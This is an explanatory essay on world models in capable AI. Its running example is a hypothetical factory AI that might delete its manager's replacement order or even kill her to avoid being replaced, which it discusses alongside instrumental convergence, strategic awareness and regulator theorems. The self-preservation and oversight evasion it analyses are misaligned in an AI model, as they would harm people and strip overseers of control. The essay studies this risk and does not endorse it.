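# Would a powerful AI understand people, killing and its usefulness? World models in capable AI systems

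## What an AI would have to know before killing could look useful

A world model is information inside a system that lets it predict what happens next, including the results of its own actions. A chess program has one if it can work out the position after each legal move, and a person crossing a road has a model of the traffic. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether capable machines need world models, and about how much of the world today's machines model. The disagreement matters to AI safety because some of the best-known accounts of how AI could destroy humanity involve a system that kills people, or takes power from them, to achieve a goal that has nothing to do with people. To do that on purpose, the system would have to know a fair amount about people.

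Suppose a company puts an AI in charge of a gearbox factory and tells it to maximise the number of gearboxes that leave the loading dock. The AI schedules the machines, orders the steel and reads the company's email. After a year, the factory's manager decides to replace the AI with another firm's product at the end of the month. The AI's instructions mention neither the manager nor killing. Could killing her still turn up in the AI's planning as a way to ship more gearboxes?

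### Four pieces of knowledge

Killing could look useful to an AI only if the AI knew four things. Here, "knowing" something means holding the information in a form that can guide action. Whether the AI has experiences or a richer kind of understanding is a separate question.

1. People exist, as distinct things in the world.
2. People have beliefs and plans, and they can intervene in what the AI does.
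3. Death ends a person's ability to intervene, and certain actions cause death.
4. The result would serve the AI's goal: more gearboxes would leave the dock if the manager died than if she lived.

A factory AI could run well for a long time without knowing that people exist. Its inputs might be badge swipes, sensor readings and a queue of orders, with nothing to link a badge, an email signature and a voice on the intercom to the same manager. It might still interfere with its own replacement. If it had learned by trial and error that output stays high when it deletes a certain kind of message, it would delete the manager's order to replace it without any concept of a manager.

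An AI that could pick out the manager but knew nothing of her beliefs and plans would treat her as an obstacle to route around, like a pallet left in an aisle. Once it knows about her beliefs and plans, it could consider killing her, but it could also consider persuading her, deceiving her or offering her a deal.

Knowledge about death includes what a death changes and which actions cause it, and an AI could have one kind of knowledge without the other. It might have read that dead people sign no contracts but have no idea which of its own actions would kill anyone. Or it might know from safety manuals exactly what a hydraulic press does to a human body without realizing that a manager killed by one could no longer sign a contract.

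Knowing that her death would serve the goal is the most demanding of the four, because it requires a forecast. The company asked for output from the factory, whether or not this AI runs it. If the replacement would run the factory better, the manager's plan serves the goal and the AI has no reason to resist it. If she has already signed the contract, her death would not cancel it. A death on the premises would also bring the police, who would stop production. Whether such a forecast would ever favour killing is a separate dispute.

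An AI needs none of this knowledge to kill by accident. A scheduler that speeds up a conveyor until a guard rail fails can kill a worker while holding no information about workers. The four pieces matter for killing as a means, when the AI acts in order to cause the death. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) draws a similar distinction in its mathematical definition of intention for artificial agents, under which an agent intends to cause an outcome when that outcome is its reason for behaving as it does.

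### World models, policies and language models

An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action, given its situation and its goal. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes a policy as π(a | h, g), the probability of taking action a given the history h of what the agent has seen and done and the task g. A world model predicts how the world will change after an action. In the simplest notation it is p(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world will be in state s′ next if it is in state s now and the agent does a. The factory AI's policy might produce the action "order more steel". Its world model, if it has one, would predict that the steel arrives on Thursday and that output rises the week after.

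Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) did much to popularize the term "world model" in modern machine learning. Their agent had a large neural network, which first learned a compressed model of a game-like environment, and a small controller, which then learned to perform the task using that model. A later survey with the same title, *World Models* (2026), defines the term to cover both how an environment changes over time and how that change depends on the agent's actions. Other researchers use the term more loosely. Zhu complains that they apply it to video generators, simulators and programs that predict actions and observations together.

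The looseness causes trouble because a system can contain information about the world without having a world model. A representation is an internal state that tracks some feature of the world, whether or not the system uses it to predict or plan. For example, some internal state of the factory AI might rise and fall with the number of people on the floor. That state would represent head count, but it would not by itself let the AI predict what happens when everyone goes home.

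Many of the systems at issue are language models or were developed from them. A language model is a neural network that first learns to predict text. This stage, called pretraining, adjusts the network on a very large body of data until it predicts each next fragment well. The network then usually gets further training to follow instructions and to act. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and those that earn reward become more likely. As Zhu notes, nobody designed next-word prediction to teach a network how environments behave, although the text is full of people describing what they did and what happened as a result.

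### Holding information, using it and having a reason to use it

A network can hold information that makes no difference to what it does. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose a test for when a network uses a world model, illustrated with an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner. A network receives images from a camera and drives the motors. Suppose it contains a simplified state that matches the robot's true position on a floor plan of the room. The network uses that state if it computes the position from the image and then the motor command from the position, with the position being enough to determine the command. If researchers could read the position out of the network but the motors responded to something else, such as the brightness of the wall ahead, the network would encode the position without using it.

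Li and colleagues add conditions to rule out matches that result trivially from the data or the task. They leave the effects of actions for later work, so what passes their test may be closer to a representation the system uses than to a model that would let the vacuum cleaner predict what happens if it turns left.

The factory AI has read the manager's email explaining her plan. Its network may well encode the plan, and so let it answer a question about the plan correctly, without the computation that schedules the machines ever using that information. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) argues that even if a text predictor like GPT-3 had a sophisticated model of the world, it would not count as the kind of system he worries about unless it used that model to generate plans. A program that writes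 an excellent business plan on request does not count either, unless it selects its outputs to promote some objective. Carlsmith does not require any particular internal machinery, only that the system come close enough to planning that people can predict its behaviour by assuming that it plans.

The information an AI uses in its plans does not determine its goals. David Hume thought that beliefs move nobody to act without a desire. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) draws on Hume to support what he calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The factory AI might know that the manager's death would keep it running but have goals that make this fact irrelevant. An AI also needs the ability to kill, and one that can only print schedules has no direct way to hurt anyone, whatever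 its knowledge and goals. Knowing that killing would be useful, choosing to kill and being able to kill are therefore three different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

A system can have a great deal of data about death without knowing which actions cause it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels.

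The lowest of Pearl's three levels is association, or seeing, which concerns how observing X changes what one should expect of Y. Pearl writes this as P(y | x) and gives the example that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. The second level is intervention, or doing, which concerns what happens to Y if somebody sets X. This is written P(y | do(x)), where "do" means that X is set rather than just observed. A shop owner who wants to know what would happen if she doubled a price cannot find out from sales records alone, because prices rose in the past under conditions that may not hold now. The highest level is counterfactuals, or imagining, which concerns what would have happened if X had been different, given what actually happened. Information from a higher level can answer questions at a lower one, but not the other way round.

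An invented example shows how badly observed correlations can mislead about the effects of an action. In a town of 1,000 people, 100 are gravely ill. Somebody calls an ambulance for 90 of the ill and, through false alarms, for 10 of the healthy. Of the ill, 20% die if an ambulance comes and 50% die if none does. No healthy person dies.

| | Ambulance came | No ambulance came |
|---|---|---|
| Gravely ill | 90 people, 18 deaths | 10 people, 5 deaths |
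| Healthy | 10 people, 0 deaths | 890 people, 0 deaths |
| Everybody | 100 people, 18 deaths (18%) | 900 people, 5 deaths (about 0.6%) |

If the town sent an ambulance to everybody, 20 people in 1,000 (2%) would die, compared with 50 (5%) if it sent none. Anyone who looked only at the bottom row would wrongly conclude that ambulances are deadly.

The two sets of figures differ because they weight the ill and the healthy differently. Nine in ten of the people who got an ambulance were gravely ill, so the observed death rate is 0.9 × 20%, or 18%. To find the effect of sending an ambulance to everybody, Pearl's adjustment formula weights each group by its share of the whole town:

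P(death | do(ambulance)) = Σ P(death | ambulance, z) × P(z) = 0.20 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9 = 0.02

Here z is a person's health, and the sum runs over "gravely ill" and "healthy". The same sum for sending no ambulance is 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.05.

The formula assumes that illness leads to ambulances and that ambulances do not cause the illness, but nothing in the table shows this. If ambulances did cause the illness, and nothing else linked the two, every count in the table could stay the same, and sending an ambulance to everybody would kill 18% of the town. Pearl points out, about a case with the same structure, that data on the three variables can neither confirm nor refute the assumed direction of the arrows, so whoever uses the formula has to get that knowledge from somewhere else.

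Suppose the factory AI also runs the site's emergency line, and the manager collapses at her desk. If the AI knew only the correlation, it would predict that cancelling her ambulance cuts her risk of death from 18% to under 1%. For a gravely ill person, cancelling actually raises the risk from 20% to 50%. An AI that relied on the correlation and was trying to kill her would therefore make sure the ambulance came. To use killing as a means, an AI must know the effects of its interventions, at least for the few actions that matter.

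Systems can get such knowledge by acting. Children learn what their actions do by playing with things, as Pearl observes, and researchers learn it from randomised trials. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) reproduces a table that matches the levels to kinds of machine learning. The table places learning from a fixed set of examples at the level of seeing, and bandit algorithms, which try out options and record the payoffs, at the level of doing.

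*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes from the hierarchy that virtually all current large language models are provably stuck at association, since they learn only from observational data. The mathematics shows only that a system can't get from correlations to effects without further causal knowledge, a qualification the paper itself includes. Even a network trained only on text can pick up causal claims from it, such as a first-aid manual's statement that ambulances save lives. A language model trained with reinforcement learning has also learned from the results of its own outputs.

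Answering a counterfactual question takes still more knowledge. One such question is whether an ambulance would have saved a particular patient among the five gravely ill people who died without one. Out of every 100 people as ill as she was, 50 die without an ambulance and 20 die with one. If ambulances never kill anyone who would have recovered alone, the 20 are all among the 50, and an ambulance would have saved 30 of the 50, or 60%. If the 20 are entirely different people, killed by the journey, an ambulance would have saved all 50. No trial can show which is right, because nobody can both send an ambulance to a patient and withhold it from her. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025), which studies how to narrow such ranges, explains that an exact answer about an individual requires a fully specified causal model, including the mechanisms.

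An AI planning a death would not need that answer, but it would need to know the likely effect of an action it had not yet taken. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) examines an objection to Pearl's scheme from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who argues that the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning, so the upper two levels blur. He may be right, but the objection matters little here because the ambulance example depends on the difference between the lower two.

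### Instrumental convergence and strategic awareness

The factory AI's knowledge can give it a reason to act against a manager even if it doesn't dislike managers. Something is instrumentally useful when it helps achieve a further goal, and instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means, such as resources and survival, serve almost any final goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper published in conference proceedings in early 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless somebody explicitly counteracted the tendency. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, is a chess robot. A robot that aims only at playing chess has a reason to keep people away from its off switch, because it can't play chess once somebody has switched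 it off.

Bostrom gave the instrumental convergence thesis its usual wording. He argues that certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He dislikes calling these values "drives" because the word suggests an inner urge. People have good instrumental reasons to file tax returns, but we don't say they have a drive to do so. In his account, an agent might have reason to eliminate threats to itself, and he explains in a footnote how this applies to people: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

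The two cases in that footnote require different amounts of knowledge. An AI that kills people because it sees them as threats needs all four pieces. An AI that takes the land, power or materials people depend on could kill them as a side effect while knowing little about their beliefs and plans, although it would probably meet resistance it had not predicted.

The instrumental convergence thesis presupposes knowledge, as its proponents say explicitly, though its strength is disputed. Bostrom holds that, other things being equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further and claims that just about any intelligence that understood its environment and its own place in it well enough would prefer not to share the universe with rival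 superintelligences.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) writes in *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence* that people probably need not worry that an AI will fight for control of its off-switch until it knows that it has one and that pressing it would keep the AI from its other goals. The entry *Big-picture strategic awareness* in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, lists the background knowledge this requires: that the system is an AI, that it runs on a computer, that the programmers around it are agents it can model, and that it is part of a complicated world that can affect whether it achieves its goals.

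Carlsmith cites that entry's idea as closely related to his own concept of strategic awareness. An AI that plans has strategic awareness if the models it plans with represent reasonably accurately the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real world. As a rough test, he asks whether the system could say what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a person could, and whether it plans with the same models that produce those answers. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, fails this test because its models cover only the Go board. Strategic awareness comes in degrees, and it differs from situational awareness, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes as a system's awareness that it is an AI and of whether it is in training or in use.

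Strategic awareness appears in the first of the six premises in Carlsmith's argument. That premise is that by 2070 people will be able to build, at an affordable cost, systems that have advanced capabilities, make plans and are strategically aware. The second is that there will be strong incentives to build them. The third is that it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. The last three are that some systems will seek power with very damaging results, that this will grow until people have permanently lost control, and that the loss will be an existential catastrophe. In 2021 Carlsmith put the probability that all six are true at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. People could lose control permanently without being killed, so the argument could succeed even if no AI's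 plans involved anyone's death.

In a later essay, the second in a series on solving the alignment problem, Carlsmith explains why awareness comes so early. An AI cannot choose a harmful option unless its search for plans finds it, and the search will not find it unless the AI's model of the world is good enough to show how to gain power and what that power would be useful for. Even then, the search can miss the option. He also adds conditions unrelated to knowledge. The AI must care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period for the power to become useful, and its options and motives together must favour the attempt. He compares the AI to an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She may see exactly how to do it and still not take the money because she likes her job, thinks stealing is wrong or fears getting caught.

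### Where opinions divide

Some people argue that controlling a system well requires a model of it, so an AI able to steer a world full of people would have a model of people. Recent theorems about capable agents formalize part of this argument. Others argue from the training data that a network that learns from what humans have written and recorded will learn about people, including their plans and deaths. Some researchers reply that competence needs no world model, because a system can act well on learned responses without predicting anything. Others accept that an AI could learn about people but think its builders could keep it ignorant of them. Among those who expect a powerful AI to have the knowledge, some think it would conclude that killing people serves its goal, and some think it would find better ways to achieve that goal. Some also hope that an AI that really understood people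 would therefore not harm them.

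## The argument that controlling a system requires a model of it

An AI could run the gearbox factory from a long list that pairs each situation with the right response. Alternatively, it could predict what each possible response would lead to and choose the one with the best result. Only the AI that predicts has a world model. Many people find it obvious that anything good at controlling a complicated system must make some predictions, and since 1970 several researchers have tried to prove it.

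### Why a model is worth having

Suppose the factory's steel supplier goes bankrupt, which has never happened before and isn't on the list. An AI with a model can predict the results of buying steel elsewhere or using up the stock, and compare them before choosing. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024), Imran Thobani says this idea underlies much of the belief that intelligent creatures need internal models, and he cites the psychologist Kenneth Craik as an early source.

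A model also stays useful when the goal changes. Knowing that a lathe overheats after six hours helps the AI whether the company wants more gearboxes, cheaper gearboxes or quieter ones. A list of responses learned for making more gearboxes may be useless if the company asks for fewer.

An agent can make some mistakes only once. Nobody learns by trial and error that a fall from a tower kills, for example. The factory AI can't learn from its own replacement either, because afterwards it no longer chooses anything. The AI would have to predict its replacement in order to avoid it deliberately.

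Training weakens this last point. Developers can run thousands of copies of an AI in simulation, where failure is harmless, and reinforce whatever the surviving copies did. The result might be an AI that deletes the manager's messages without predicting anything. But its habits would fit only the threats in the simulation, so a manager who arranged the replacement by telephone might succeed.

### The argument from economy

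Once there are many possible goals, a model also takes less space than a list of responses. In an invented world with 20 states and 5 actions, a full model gives the probability of each next state for every combination of state and action, or at most 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 numbers. If every action has a fixed result in each state, the model needs only 100 entries, one for each combination.

Now suppose that each request gives the agent a set of acceptable states, and the agent has to reach any one of them. Twenty states form 2^20 = 1,048,576 sets. An agent that memorised an action for every combination of state and set would need 20 × 2^20 entries, or about 21 million. Most real environments have far more than 20 states, and the number of entries more than doubles with each added state.

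The comparison overstates the model's advantage, however, because an agent can memorise more efficiently. If every action has a fixed result and the agent only needs the shortest route, it can store the number of steps between each pair of states and the first action on the shortest route between them. Given a set of acceptable states, the agent looks up the nearest one, takes the stored action, and repeats this from wherever it ends up. With 400 distances and 400 actions, it can handle all of the million or so goals without predicting what any action will do.

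Those 800 numbers contain part of a model. Wherever the stored distance is 1, the stored action reaches the target in one step, so an observer could tell what that action does. The observer could not work out exactly what the remaining actions do, because the shortest routes never use them.

The trick fails when actions have uncertain results, because the best action may then depend on all the acceptable states together, and the nearest one may be the wrong one to aim at. It also makes updating harder. If a machine breaks and one action now has a different result, the model needs one new entry, while distances all over the table may need recalculating. Efficiency is a reason for a designer to choose a model, and it may lead a training process with limited space to favour one, but it doesn't prove that every capable agent has one.

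### Conant and Ashby's theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) believed they had proved that controlling a system requires a model of it. They worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. They thought their theorem meant that anyone designing a regulator had to build a model of the system it would control, and that neurologists could conclude that the brain must model its environment.

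In their set-up, S is the state of the system, R is what the regulator does, and the two together determine the outcome, Z = ψ(R, S). For example, a building might have cold, mild and hot days, each a third of the time, and a regulator that can heat, cool or do nothing. The room ends up at 20 degrees if the regulator heats on cold days, cools on hot days and does nothing on mild ones. If it does nothing on a cold day, the room ends up at 10 degrees.

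Conant and Ashby count a regulator as optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy measures how widely the outcomes spread:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The entropy of the outcome is zero when the outcome is always the same. Conant and Ashby assume that the probabilities of the system's states stay constant, and they describe the regulator by p(R | S), the probability of each action given the system's state. The regulator in their proof can therefore respond directly to the system's true state.

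Suppose that on cold days the regulator tosses a coin to decide whether to heat. The room will be at 20 degrees on five days in six and at 10 degrees on the other, which gives an entropy of about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always heats on cold days, the entropy falls to zero. More generally, if a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state of the system, shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall always lowers the entropy. An optimal regulator must therefore produce a single outcome for each state of the system.

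An optimal regulator might choose at random between two actions that have the same outcome, such as switching on either of two identical heaters. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator has no such randomness, so its action is a deterministic function of the system's state, R = h(S). They regard such a regulator as a model because its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping h".

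The title covers every good regulator, but the proof covers only the simplest ones, and Conant and Ashby concede in the paper that more complex regulators can do just as well. "Simplest" here means free of pointless randomness, which has little to do with how hard a device is to build.

A bigger problem is that a constant counts as a function. Thobani imagines a golfer on a green that slopes so that every putt drops into the hole. The simplest optimal regulator holds the putter at a fixed angle, say 63 degrees, wherever the hole is. This regulator passes Conant and Ashby's test, yet nobody could learn anything about the hole's location from the putter's angle.

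Even when the action varies with the state, the regulator does not need to infer anything, because it receives the state directly. A heater switched by an outdoor thermometer would qualify. Low entropy also does not mean a good result, since a system that reliably held the room at 40 degrees would score as well as one that held it at 20.

*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, an online essay that extends the proof to regulators with partial information, points out that theorems of this kind concern only the relation between inputs and outputs, not how the regulator works inside. Thobani documents that psychologists and roboticists have nonetheless cited the 1970 paper as proof that brains or robots need internal models. Some of them meant models that can simulate possible futures, which Conant and Ashby's proof does not address.

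### Wentworth's repair

In 2021 John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, revised the theorem to constrain what goes on inside the agent. He replaced the goal of low entropy with high expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probability, and he let the agent see only evidence about the system instead of its true state. Under these conditions, the simplest optimal agent behaves as though it first worked out how probable each state was given the evidence, and then acted on those probabilities alone. This is still a result about behaviour, because an agent could behave this way without calculating any probabilities.

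Wentworth then added a memory and a delay. The agent receives evidence X and stores some information, M, before it knows what its task will be. Later it receives Y, which determines the task, and it has to act on M and Y without looking at X again.

The factory AI might read the morning's email before it learns what the afternoon's job is. On Monday the email shows that the manager is on site, and on Tuesday it shows that she is away. If the job is to get a safety certificate signed, the AI should take the certificate to her office on Monday and send it to her deputy on Tuesday. If the job is to make fifty gearboxes, it should do the same thing on both days. If its memory were identical on the two days, it would respond to each job the same way on both, and so would handle the certificate wrongly on one of them. An AI that always acts optimally must therefore store something different on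 Monday and Tuesday if the certificate job is possible.

The general result requires a range of tasks rich enough that, whenever two pieces of evidence imply different probabilities for the state of the system, the best action differs in at least one possible task. An optimal agent's memory must then distinguish the two pieces of evidence. If the memory also holds as little information as possible, it makes no other distinctions, so M(X) = M(X′) exactly when P(S | X) = P(S | X′). Such a memory encodes the agent's probabilities for the state of the system.

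This improves on the 1970 result because the agent has to carry the information and act on it. But it assumes an optimal system, and real systems are not optimal. An AI that kept a copy of every email would also satisfy the first half of the result without having processed any of them. The stored information is about the current state of the world and need not include how the agent's actions would change that state, so it may be a representation without being a full world model.

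How far Wentworth's result applies to killing depends largely on the range of tasks the AI might be given. An AI whose possible tasks often depend on what the manager knows and plans must keep track of both. But the result doesn't show that the AI must store whether she is alive unless some possible task could depend on it.

### The internal model principle

Control engineers have their own theorem, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. Suppose a car on cruise control is climbing a long, even slope at exactly the set speed. The error is zero, so the controller gets no information about the hill from it, but it still has to supply extra throttle. It must therefore store the extra amount internally. In practice, it does this with a running total of past errors, which stops changing once the error reaches zero. If the road rose and fell in a regular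 wave, the controller would need a part that could generate a wave of the same frequency.

Wonham (2018) asserts the principle for a very general class of systems. If a controller uses feedback from its errors and regulates perfectly, it has an internal model. If a controller regulates perfectly even when the system changes slightly, it must have both error feedback and an internal model.

These models can contain very little information. The cruise control's model of the hill is a single constant number. Nobody could use that number to predict what would happen if the driver braked.

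*The Internal Model Principle*, an online explainer, gives a short proof of the abstract version of the principle. The proof assumes that the whole system, meaning the controller and its surroundings, stays within a set of good states. While it does, the controller's next state depends only on its present state, because there is no error to correct. The proof also assumes that any two different states of the whole system eventually lead to a difference in what the controller does. If two different states of the whole system had the same controller state, the controller would go through the same sequence from both, which contradicts the second assumption. So each state of the whole system has its own controller state, and anyone who knew which states matched could track the surroundings by watching the controller.

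A reader of the explainer objected that the argument seems to assume its conclusion. The explainer's author largely agreed, but replied that the interesting part is Wonham's claim that working controllers do meet the assumptions.

Under the internal model principle, one system can count as a model of another just because their states match. *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle*, a follow-up essay, gives the example of two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton. Their hands match perfectly, so each counts as a model of the other, but smashing the Brighton clock would not affect the one in Aberystwyth. The essay also points out that the principle covers only the good states and leaves open what the controller would do outside them. That gap is serious here because an AI that schemed to stop its own replacement would need to predict what happens when things go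 wrong for it, as well as how the factory runs on a normal day.

Thobani argues that these theorems define "model" too loosely. His main example is a bicycle with a suspension spring, whose length is different for each height of the ground under the front wheel. He shows that on suitable terrain the bicycle satisfies both the principle's assumptions and its definition of a model. But the spring's length depends only on the ground under the wheel at that moment, so nobody could remove the spring and use it to predict the road ahead. He also gives the example of a rock on a beach whose radioactive decay keeps time. Someone who groups the rock's states cleverly enough can match them to the rise and fall of the waves, but the rock makes no use of the match.

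In Thobani's view, these cases don't involve genuine models, because a genuine model makes predictions about its target that an agent can use to succeed at something. Li and colleagues apply a similar test to neural networks when they check whether a network acts on the state it encodes. Thobani thinks these particular theorems are no evidence that intelligent agents need models, but he does not conclude that agents can do without them, and he hopes somebody will prove a better theorem. His examples are a weaker objection to Wentworth's version, in which the agent has to act on what it stored.

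### The thermostat

A room thermostat looks like a clear counterexample to the claim that control requires a model. It turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when the room is warm enough, and it works in any ordinary house without a model of the walls, the weather or the people who open the windows. In the comments on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a reader complains that a thermostat does regulate something, yet falls outside the theorem. The author replies that the theorem describes a toy model, which is of interest for thinking about agents but of little use for building a better thermostat.

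Conant and Ashby call control that reacts to errors primitive. A thermostat, for example, does nothing until the room has cooled, so the temperature always wobbles. They contrast this with a cow in a stream of icy air. The cow's skin senses the cold and its body starts making heat at once, so its blood warms without cooling first. A regulator can in principle be perfect only if it responds to causes instead of waiting for errors.

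The answer is fair, but it weakens the argument considerably. A room's temperature can vary by a degree without bothering anyone. Where errors are small and easy to reverse, a device can do its job well by reacting to them, and Rodney Brooks later built robots on a similar principle. Much of a factory's daily work also tolerates such errors. The AI's own replacement is different, because the AI would have no later chance to correct the error.

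### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, accept that thermostats are regulators and prove a theorem that covers them. They treat the agent and its environment as two machines that affect each other step by step, with no randomness. Some combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good combinations that the agent and environment never leave once inside.

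An observer can then attribute beliefs to the agent. When the agent is in state x, the observer takes it to believe that the environment is in one of the states that go with x in R:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

Suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. The room warms by one degree a minute when the heating is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat switches the heating off when it reads 24 and on when it reads 20. Once the room is between 20 and 23 degrees with the heating on, or between 21 and 24 with it off, one of these two conditions will always hold. So an observer can say that the thermostat believes the room is between 20 and 23 degrees whenever the heating is on, and between 21 and 24 whenever it is off.

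These beliefs also update consistently. If the heating is on and the thermostat reads 24, the thermostat switches the heating off, and the belief that goes with "off" allows for 24. The beliefs may lose details, such as the exact reading, but they never rule out a temperature that the room might have. Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator, in their sense, exactly when an observer can give it beliefs that update consistently and according to which its goal is always met. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) reaches a related result under the stronger assumptions of the control engineers.

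The thermostat in the example has two internal states, on and off. The temperatures in its "beliefs" come from the observer, who knows how the room behaves and has worked out R. Virgo and colleagues write that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent, and that another observer might attribute different ones, although the patterns that make such a reading possible are real.

Virgo and colleagues also accept that some of the models are trivial. A doorstop satisfies the theorem, but it has only one state, so the belief an observer attributes to it can never change. At the other extreme is a detective who eliminates suspects one by one. She also satisfies the theorem, and the beliefs it attributes to her change with each clue and should reflect what she has found out. Conant and Ashby had inferred that a designer should always begin by building a model, but Virgo and colleagues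 decline to draw that conclusion from their own result.

A doorstop in the manager's office does its job in surroundings that include the manager, so an observer could credit it with a belief about her. But the doorstop can't work out what her death would change. To show whether the factory AI could work this out, a theorem would have to require more of the agent than staying within bounds. Some recent theorems do, by requiring low regret, which means performance close to the best possible, across many tasks.

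## What recent theorems prove about capable agents

Several recent theorems are about what capable agents must know. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that can carry out almost any instruction in its world, including instructions with many steps. The paper proves that an observer can work out roughly how that world behaves by seeing how the agent responds to different instructions. The agent's policy must therefore contain that information.

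### The world, the goals and the agent

The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability of each next state, P(s′ | s, a), depends only on the present state and the action, and it doesn't change over time. The agent always sees the true state, and it can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. This last assumption is especially important for killing, because death can't be reversed.

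A goal specifies a set of states, or of states and actions together, and whether the agent must satisfy this now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a chain that the agent must complete in order, or they can be alternatives, where achieving any one is enough. The goal depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest chain.

Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The repair is a sequence of steps that must all succeed, while finding the engineer and reporting the fault counts as a single sub-goal. The robot should look for an engineer if the repair is difficult, and attempt the repair if engineers are hard to find.

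The agent's policy involves no randomness and does not have to be perfect. A failure rate, δ, limits its regret:

P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves it)

If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this robot must succeed at least 60% of the time. The condition must hold for every goal up to depth n. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works inside or how it was trained.

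### Betting on ten tries

The proof uses situations where the agent has to bet. Suppose the factory AI can tell a robot arm to press a bearing into a gearbox, and the bearing goes in properly 70% of the time. The AI is instructed either to press a green button and then have at most six of ten tries succeed, or to press a red button and then have more than six of ten succeed. It can't change the chance that a try succeeds, so its only decision is which button to press.

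The observer then repeats the instruction with other numbers in place of six. If k stands for that number, the chances are as follows.

| k | At most k successes (green) | More than k successes (red) | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Green |

A perfect agent presses red for every k up to 6 and green from k = 7. An observer who didn't know how reliable the arm was could estimate it from the switch, because a perfect agent switches at 7 only if each try has a chance of success between about 0.645 and 0.741. More tries would narrow the range.

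An imperfect agent can switch at the wrong k, but its failure rate limits how far off it can be. With δ = 0.5, the agent may press a button if that button's chance is at least half the other's. At k = 5 it must press red and at k = 8 it must press green, because the other button's chance is only 15%, well under half of 85%. At k = 6 it may already press green, since 35% is more than half of 65%, and at k = 7 it may still press red. So it first switches at 6, 7 or 8.

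An agent that always pressed the same button would fail badly. For example, at k = 0, green wins only if all ten tries fail, which happens about six times in a million. The good regulator theorem of 1970 did not rule out agents that always act the same way.

In the general proof, the arm becomes any action a in any state s, and a success becomes a move to some state s′. After each try, the agent must return to s before trying again. It always can, because it can reach every state from every other and the goals set no deadline. The trips back therefore don't affect the odds, and only P(s′ | s, a) determines which bet is better. An observer who goes through every combination of s, a and s′ recovers the whole model. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, ten values of k for each of the 2,000 combinations make 20,000 bets. The agent has to do well only on these bets, a tiny part of all the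 goals it might receive.

A sceptic could object that the theorem assumes its conclusion, since an agent that bets well on how often an action works obviously has information about how often it works. The objection has some merit, but ordinary tasks involve the same kind of choice. When the maintenance robot decides between the repair and the engineer, it is in effect betting on which is more likely to succeed, although nobody has asked it for a probability. The theorem shows that the probabilities can be worked out from enough choices of this kind.

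### How accurate the recovered model is

If P is a true probability and P̂ is the observer's estimate of it, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.7 and a perfect agent, the error is at most about 0.22 at n = 10 and 0.065 at n = 100, where n is the number of sub-goals. Each try in the betting task uses two sub-goals, one for taking the action in the right state and one for the result, and pressing the button uses one more. Ten tries therefore make a goal of depth 21, for which the error is at most about 0.145. Richens and colleagues use n for the depth when they state the theorem and for the number of tries when they prove it, so readers who confuse the two will misjudge how demanding the theorem is.

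The observer can recover accurate probabilities from an agent with any failure rate δ below 1, if the goals are deep enough. An agent with δ = 0.9 may achieve its goals only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but its error bound at depth 991 is the same as the best possible agent's at depth 100. The bound is zero for outcomes that are certain or impossible, so the observer recovers their probabilities exactly.

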